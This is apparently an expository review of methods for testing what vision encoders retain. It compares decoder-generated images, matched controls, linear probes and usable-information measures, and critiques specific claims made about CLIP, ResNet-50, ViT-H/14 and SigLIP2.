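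For most questions about attributes, the best control is another image of the same class. To test whether an encoder registers the ground under a cow, a researcher could take 20 photographs of cows on snow and 20 of cows on grass, generate one image from each photograph's feature, and have viewers who don't know the sources count the images with snow. If the encoder ignores the ground and anything related to it, snow should be equally rare in both groups. If the true rates were equal, the chance of finding snow in 18 of the 20 images from the snow photographs and none of the 20 from the grass photographs would be less than one in a hundred million. With the guided decoder, the 40 runs would take about four days.

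The researcher would learn less from the experiment about how much evidence a single image provides. Even if none of the 20 control runs produced a snowy image, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit), so the likelihood ratio for one snowy image might be only about 6. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researcher would need about 300 control runs without a snowy image, which would take a month on one graphics card.

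Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a measure based on the same comparison for studies that reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity. They run the finished system on the brain data from a different trial, keep the random seeds the same, and see how far the score $s$ drops:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{real}}] - \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{control}}], \qquad \tilde{D} = \frac{D}{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{real}}] - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

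In an encoder study, another image's feature takes the place of the other trial. Suppose pairwise identification is 90% with the right features, 50% with features from other classes and 80% with features from the same class. Then $\tilde{D}$ is 1 for the first control and 0.25 for the second, so class information alone is enough for three quarters of the above-chance score. Zhang, Liang and Zhou describe the measure as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data. Such controls are uncommon. Of the ten imagery studies they examined, one fully reported such a control, five partially reported one, and none reported a recovery check.

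Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that a control must include every selection step in the real procedure. For the guided decoder, this means using the same guidance weight, number of rounds and rule for keeping the best image. They also warn that some controls can't isolate the effect of the information they remove, because removing it changes other things too. For example, cows on snow may have thicker coats than cows on grass, so an encoder that registers only the coat could still produce a difference in the snow count.

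A useful control for the existing ratings of the guided decoder could reuse the same generated images. The three students, or preferably new raters, would compare them with other photographs of the same class, without knowing which pairs are genuine. If the mean score for ImageNet sources stayed about the same, the ratings would show that the images match the right class, but not the individual photograph.

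## When an attribute can be read off the images

Suppose a generated image leaves out the collar that a dog wears in the source photograph. Suppose also that the image closely matches the target feature and looks natural, and that the generator draws dogs with collars often enough. The argument's fourth premise is that the missing collar then shows whether the encoder encodes collars. Researchers use "encodes" in at least four senses, and the missing collar is evidence about only some of them.

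### Four meanings of "encodes"

An encoder is sensitive to an attribute if its feature changes when only that attribute of the image changes. The attribute is recoverable over a set of images if any two images in the set with the same feature also have the same value of the attribute. It is readable if a simple probe, usually a linear classifier trained on labelled features, can predict it from the feature. It is used if it affects the output of a later layer or the result of a task.

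The four-pixel encoder, which counts the white pixels in the top and bottom rows, is enough to separate all four. Add a later step that receives the two counts and answers whether the top row has exactly one white pixel:

| Attribute | Sensitive | Recoverable | Readable by a linear probe | Used by the later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-left pixel is white | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| The only white pixel is on the left | No | Yes, over a restricted set | Yes, over that set | No |
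| The top row has exactly one white pixel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bottom row has a white pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Turning the top-left pixel white always raises the first count by one, but a count of one doesn't show which of the two pixels is white. In the second row of the table, the restricted set contains two images, one with a white pixel at the top left and the other with one at the bottom right. Within this set, the feature (1, 0) always means "left", but moving the pixel sideways leaves the feature unchanged. In the third row, the answer is yes for a count of 1 and no for 0 or 2, so a linear classifier can't get all three right because it can divide the scale in only one place.

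If an attribute is recoverable over a set, two images in the set that differ in the attribute must have different features. The encoder must therefore be sensitive to every edit that changes the attribute and keeps the image in the set. It can be insensitive to an edit of a recoverable attribute only if the edit takes the image outside the set, as moving the pixel sideways does. The green lawns that Dosovitskiy and Brox's network restored from greyscale HOG features are an example, because recolouring a lawn purple takes the image outside the set of natural photographs.

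### What a missing attribute shows

For a real encoder, recoverability needs a tolerance, because two photographs practically never have identical features. An attribute $a$ is recoverable at the target $\varphi_0$, over a set $X$ and with tolerance $\delta$, if

$$a(x) = a(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X \text{ with } \|f(x)-\varphi_0\| \le \delta,\ \|f(x')-\varphi_0\| \le \delta$$

This is a claim about every matching image, so one counterexample refutes it. If the source photograph has a collar and a natural-looking image within the tolerance has none, the feature doesn't determine whether the dog wears a collar. A generated dog with a collar is much weaker evidence that it does, because thousands of other matching dogs could lack one. Even if all the samples have collars, the collars may come from the generator rather than the feature.

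However, the counterexample isn't evidence that the encoder is insensitive to the collar. In the four-pixel example, the source has a white top-left pixel and its match has a black one, even though the encoder always responds to that pixel. The top-right pixel turned white, which compensated for the change. Similarly, removing the collar may have moved the feature, and a slightly greener background may have moved it back.

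One counterexample also does not show that the feature contains no information about collars. If nine out of ten natural images with this feature show a collar, anyone who guesses "collar" from the feature will usually be right, so it would be wrong to call the information "lost". Estimating that share requires representative samples of such images, which a guided decoder does not provide.

If the matching image is unnatural, even the conclusion about recoverability fails. An image of a five-legged dog is not a natural photograph, so it can't be a counterexample to a claim about natural photographs. The real photographs with nearly the same feature might all show four-legged dogs. The match refutes recoverability only over a larger set that includes images of malformed animals, and few people who use an encoder on photographs care about that set.

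### How close the match has to be

A missing attribute also means little when the match is loose. The scale to judge it by is again the shift from removing the attribute alone. If $x$ is the source photograph and $x_-$ is a copy with the collar edited out, this shift is

$$s = \|f(x_-) - f(x)\|$$

If the residual is as large as $s$, we can't conclude anything from a missing collar. If it is far smaller than $s$, the generated image is much closer to the target than the collarless source is, so other differences have probably made up for the missing collar.

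A second edit can reveal a failed search. The researcher adds a collar to the generated image and encodes it again. If the feature moves closer to the target, a better match with a collar existed and the search missed it. If the feature moves farther away, the image matches better without the collar, given everything else in it.

Some attributes shift the feature so little that almost any residual can hide them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two independent properties of its input, one an easy linear function and the other a hard nonlinear one. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. The size of a signal in the feature is therefore a poor guide to how reliably the network computes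 it or how much it matters to the task.

Variance shares can be converted into shifts. Let $D$ be the mean squared distance between the features of two random photographs, which is twice the total variance. Suppose that half of all photographs have some attribute and that it accounts for a share $r$ of the variance. The average features of the photographs with and without it are then separated by a squared distance of

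$$s^2 = 2rD$$

For the 15 photographs in the first version of their paper, Shirahama and colleagues give $D$ as 6.77 for CLIP and 716 for ResNet-50. The guided decoder's mean squared residuals are 0.076 and 8.6, a little over 1% of these values. A residual of that size can hide an attribute that accounts for up to about 0.6% of the variance. RCDM's mean squared residual for ResNet-50 is 277, or 39% of $D$, which can hide an attribute that accounts for up to 19%.

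By this rough measure, the guided decoder's matches are close enough to reveal an attribute with a 5% share, like the hard property, but RCDM's are not. Photographs differ in thousands of ways, though, so most attributes must have shares far below 5%, and a dog's collar could easily have a share below 0.6%.

### Legs, a collar and a background

That first version contains three conclusions about what encoders retain, based on three runs per encoder on each of the 15 photographs. One conclusion, that CLIP has "little sensitivity" to an object's anatomy, is based mainly on a photograph of a dog sitting outdoors. CLIP's three best images show the right type of dog with a green object around its neck and trees behind it, but the legs and tail look unnatural. The three images have squared residuals of 0.043, 0.047 and 0.078.

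The published conclusion is about sensitivity, but the match doesn't show that CLIP is insensitive to the legs. As with the malformed wolf, other changes may have cancelled the legs' effect on the features, or Stable Diffusion may draw legs badly anyway. The dog also doesn't refute recoverability over photographs, because it is unnatural. A direct test would move one leg in the source photograph and compare the resulting feature shift with the residuals, which are 0.21 to 0.28 in plain distance. A shift of 0.02 would mean that CLIP is nearly insensitive to the leg's position at this scale, while a shift of 0.5 would mean that the published conclusion is wrong.

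A test of other encoders gives some reason for doubt. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly, and guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. An encoder that registers the patches but not their arrangement can't pass, because it has no basis for giving the two pictures different labels.

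Scores varied widely across the 86 models. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one from SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%). Learning to match images with text therefore doesn't by itself make an encoder insensitive to how parts fit together. But the CLIP encoder in the dog experiment is a ResNet-50, not a transformer, and turning a wolf into an elephant is a much larger change than misplacing a leg.

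The second conclusion is that ResNet-50 loses details that a vision transformer keeps. With ResNet-50 as the encoder, all three images lack the green object around the same dog's neck. With ViT-H/14, all three dogs have something around their necks, although in one image it is red. Shirahama and colleagues connect this to the encoders' ImageNet accuracies, 77.4% for ResNet-50 and 88.6% for ViT-H/14.

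A looser match doesn't explain the missing collar, at least on the scale of distances between photographs. The squared residuals for this dog are 0.7% to 0.9% of $D$ for ResNet-50, which lost the collar, and 1.2% to 1.6% for ViT-H/14. But the relevant scale is how far the collar itself shifts the feature, which nobody has published. If removing the collar moves ResNet-50's feature by less than about 2.2, the smallest of its three unsquared residuals, none of the three images is close enough to show anything about collars.

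The number of images also matters. Suppose 30% of Stable Diffusion's dogs wear something around their necks. If the feature contained no information about collars, three fair samples would all have bare necks 34% of the time and all have something around the neck 3% of the time. The objects around all three necks in the ViT-H/14 images are therefore fairly good evidence that its feature makes a collar more likely. The three bare necks in the ResNet-50 images are consistent with a feature that contains no information about the collar, but they also wouldn't be surprising if the feature raised the probability of a collar to 50%, since they would then occur one time in eight.

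Even if ResNet-50 does lose the collar, the convolutional architecture may not be the reason. The CLIP encoder that kept the green object also uses a ResNet-50, so the training task could matter more. Encoding 50 dog photographs with all three encoders, before and after editing out the collar, would separate these possibilities far better than more images of one dog.

The third conclusion is that ViT-H/14 mostly encodes the main object and little of its surroundings. The object tends to fill a large area in ViT-H/14's images, while CLIP's images preserve more of the context. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that ViT-H/14 learned this from ImageNet, where most photographs show one prominent object near the centre.

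The decoder could also explain the missing backgrounds, because some of the images it makes from ViT-H/14 features have large black areas, which leave less room for a background whatever the feature contains. In one scene, the ViT-H/14 images did include the tall buildings in the background, though in one of them the buildings seem to be in the sky. If ImageNet's photographs were the cause, the ordinary ResNet-50's features should also leave out context, since it was trained on the same photographs.

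The claim that ViT-H/14 "neglects" the background is about sensitivity, so two sets of edited photographs could test it. The researcher would replace only the background in one set and only the object in the other, then measure how far each encoder's features shift. If the ratio of background shift to object shift is much smaller for ViT-H/14 than for CLIP, the conclusion is right. The test would need no image generation beyond the editing.

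### Probes and usable information

For readability, the standard test is a probe. Its result depends on the kind of probe, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this dependence part of the definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about an attribute $Y$, given a feature $Z$, is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

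$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[Z](Y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which access to the feature reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no feature. If the family contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information, the total that an unlimited reader could extract. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense they contain the enemy's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them has no usable information.

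The two quantities differ even for the four-pixel encoder. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, can extract half a bit about whether the top-left pixel is white, and no reader could extract more. An unlimited reader could extract a full bit about whether the top row has exactly one white pixel, but logistic regression can extract nothing. The counts that mean "no", 0 and 2, lie on either side of the count that means "yes", 1, so its best prediction is always 50%. A probe may therefore fail because the information is missing or because it is in a form the probe can't use.

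A larger family of probes can detect an attribute encoded in more ways, but it also overfits more easily and needs more labelled images. It can also help to account for information that is already available. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much better a probe predicts from a baseline and the representation together than from the baseline alone. With the class label as the baseline, this would show whether an encoder's representation of a cow standing on snow contains information about the snow beyond what the label "cow" already provides.

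Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, show how a successful probe can mislead. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as yellow bananas, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from an encoder's features, and tested them on kinds of object absent from the probes' training data. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 41.8% for the smallest version to 48.0% for the largest, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

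Some of their photographs came in pairs, an original and a copy with the object in an unusual colour. From greyscale versions of both, the probes could still predict the object's typical colour well above the baseline, but they could barely predict the actual colour of the recoloured objects. The greyscale conversion had removed the actual colour, but the encoders had recognised enough of the object to make its typical colour predictable. The claim "the feature encodes the object's colour" would therefore be true if it meant the typical colour and false if it meant the actual one.

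A model may also fail to use an attribute that can be read from its features. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover from CLIP's image features which attribute belongs to which object, with accuracy close to that of CLIP encoders fine-tuned for this task. But when CLIP compares images with captions, it treats each caption much like an unordered list of words, so "a red cube beside a blue ball" and "a blue cube beside a red ball" get similar scores for the same image.

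Poor performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that information is missing from an encoder's features. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) makes this point about CLIP's image search, which depends mostly on linear properties of its features. A language model connected to the same encoder can also extract information encoded nonlinearly.

### What reconstructors for SigLIP and SigLIP2 measure

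A decoder can also serve as a probe for the whole image. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network, called a reconstructor, for each of several frozen vision transformers. Each reconstructor uses four transformer blocks and upsampling layers to turn the encoder's final grid of feature vectors back into pixels. The training loss is the squared pixel difference over 115,000 photographs from MS-COCO. Before reconstruction, they scaled each feature vector to length 1, which discards any information in the vectors' lengths.

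They treat reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information the feature preserves. Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information is more exact. For predictors that output a Gaussian of fixed width around the reconstructed image, usable information is the reduction in squared error, up to a constant factor. Reconstruction quality therefore measures the pixel information that a network of this design can use after this much training, and another design might rank the encoders differently.

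Their main comparison is between SigLIP, which learned only to match images with text, and SigLIP2, which also learned to caption images, fill in hidden patches and imitate its own outputs. The architectures are nearly identical. They reconstructed MS-COCO validation images at each of four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels, and scored the reconstructions with two judges, a large CLIP model and a large SigLIP2 model. Each judge's score is the cosine similarity between its features for the original and the reconstruction.

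SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher than SigLIP's at every resolution with both judges. In tests on 1,000 images, the largest p-value was 0.0002, so the choice of test images doesn't explain the difference. The CLIP judge's result is an important check because a SigLIP2 judge might be biased towards its own model family. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to SigLIP2's additional training tasks, which is plausible because filling in hidden patches requires visual detail that matching a caption does not. But the training data also differed, with English-only text for SigLIP and multilingual text for SigLIP2. The extra tasks may also have made the same information easier for the reconstructor to use, rather than adding new information.

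They extended the comparison to several other encoders, including five versions of CLIP, DINOv2, the segmentation model SAM, and InternViT, which its developers trained for use with language models. Reconstructions tended to be better for encoders with higher input resolution and for those trained on image-based tasks. The effects of these differences can't be separated using the ranking, because resolution, feature size and training task vary together. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, CLIP outputs a grid of 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image has colour values. SAM takes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and outputs over 3.1 million numbers, 21 times as many as CLIP. The comparison between SigLIP and SigLIP2 at equal resolution is the only large one in which the training task changes while feature size stays fixed.

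### Changing the feature and watching the image

The same reconstructors can show what happens when someone alters a feature. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels in 1,024 photographs and encoded both versions. They then looked for a single matrix $Q$ that turns the feature vectors of each original $x$ into those of its swapped copy $x^*$, at every grid position $k$:

$$f(x^*)_k \approx Q\, f(x)_k, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad Q^2 = I$$

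The first constraint makes $Q$ orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. The second is needed because swapping the channels twice restores the image. A matrix with both properties leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the others. Strictly speaking, it is a reflection, although the paper mostly calls it a rotation.

They applied $Q$ to the features of new photographs, and the reconstructions looked almost the same as those of photographs whose colours they had swapped in the pixels. When they fitted a linear map without the constraints, most of its eigenvalues still lay near 1 or −1, so the constraints had not forced this structure on the features. Every version of the map treated each grid position separately, so the experiment shows that a colour swap needs no mixing between positions. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, a later version of the work, adds a check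 in which vision-language models confirm the colour changes.

Two further maps were linear but not orthogonal. One weakened the blue channel, and applying it repeatedly, up to 12 times, removed more and more blue. The other turned the features of greyscale images into those of their colour originals. It produced plausible colours for skin, grass, trees, sky and animals of uniform colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues infer that the geometry of the feature space reflects knowledge about the world. The probes of Chen and colleagues support a more specific account, in which the kind of object can be predicted from the greyscale feature and the map adds that object's usual colour. A greyscale photograph of a blue strawberry would be a good test of this account, because the strawberry should come out red if the account is right.

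Comparing images before and after a feature edit gives stronger evidence than examining a single image because, as with Bordes and colleagues' altered source photographs, the decoder's fixed tendencies affect both images. If only the colours change, the edit must have changed something in the feature that the decoder uses for colour.

For the colour swap, though, the evidence that SigLIP2 is sensitive to colour comes from the pairs of encoded photographs and not from the reconstructions. A researcher could test $Q$ on new pairs without producing any images, by computing

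$$\frac{\|f(x^*) - Q f(x)\|}{\|f(x^*) - f(x)\|}$$

where $Q$ acts on each position separately. A value near 0 would mean that the single matrix accounts for nearly the whole effect of the swap, and a value of 1 that it does no better than leaving the feature unchanged. The reconstructions add something that this ratio can't, because they show whether $Q$ also disturbs shapes or textures.

An edit that doesn't come from real pairs of images is less reliable, because the altered feature may not correspond to any photograph and other content can change along with the intended attribute. A forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, gives examples from a model that describes images. Replacing the internal concept "car" with "plane" also introduced a sky that was not in the picture, while replacing "dog" with "cat" left a Dalmatian's spots in place. If a decoder showed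 a sky after such an edit, that wouldn't show that the concept "plane" includes the sky. Encoding the new image and checking that its feature moved by the intended amount would catch some failures, but not this one, since a plane in the sky may match the edited feature very well.

A successful edit also doesn't show which individual numbers in the feature represent the attribute. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves for linear autoencoders that rotating the coordinates of the compressed representation, and the decoder with them, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A probe that receives all the coordinates can still predict the attribute as well as before, but an attribute that a single coordinate predicted before the rotation may now be spread over many.

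To find out whether later layers use an attribute, a researcher has to make the edit and run those layers on the result. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard from neuroscience that combines two of the four meanings. A pattern of activity counts as representing something if an observer can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. A generated image shows how a decoder responds to the edit, and the decoder is not part of the system that normally uses the feature.

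### Attributes nobody thought to test

When a researcher can name an attribute in advance, image pairs or a probe are usually a better first test than a generative decoder. Pairs that differ only in that attribute directly measure the encoder's sensitivity to it, and a probe uses a few hundred labelled photographs to measure how well the attribute can be read from the encoder's output. Both tests can mislead. An edit that removes a collar may leave a smudge that the encoder responds to, and a probe for snow may rely on the thickness of a cow's coat. But these problems are easier to find and fix than an unknown contribution from an image generator.

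A decoder can refute recoverability, which these tests can't do. A very accurate probe supports recoverability over images like those in its test set, but a failed probe doesn't refute it, as the third attribute of the four-pixel encoder shows. If a decoder produces a natural image that closely matches the feature but lacks the attribute, any probe that must give the same answer for all features within the tolerance will be wrong about either that image or the original.

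The main advantage of a decoder is that nobody has to choose the attribute first. Shirahama and colleagues generated images from the ResNet-50 feature of a photograph showing a car and, in the background, a red roof. The generated cars had red on them. A viewer notices at once that the roof's colour has moved to the car, although hardly anyone would think to label photographs for this.

The picture suggests that ResNet-50's feature registers the presence of red but not which object is red. This would make sense for a feature that averages over all 49 positions in the image. The red cars alone don't establish this hypothesis, since the search may have failed or Stable Diffusion may tend to generate red cars. But now that the researcher has a specific attribute to test, they can edit photographs so that the car and the roof swap colours. If the swap changes the feature much less than removing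 the red does, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. Linear probes like those for CLIP's attributes and objects could then check whether the feature still contains readable information about which object is red.

Unexpected attributes can also be found without generating images. *From What to How* (2025) splits CLIP's internal features into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature using only a few active components. It then calculates how much each component contributes to the match score between an image and a text, and automatically flags components whose influence is unexpected. Because the method works from this score, it finds attributes that CLIP uses, whereas a generated image can't show whether CLIP uses an attribute. However, it can only find what its components capture, and a broken arrangement of legs may not correspond to any single component.

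Computing time is another reason to use decoders for exploration and other tests for confirmation. The guided decoder takes hours to produce a single image, while the same graphics card could encode a hundred pairs of edited photographs in seconds.
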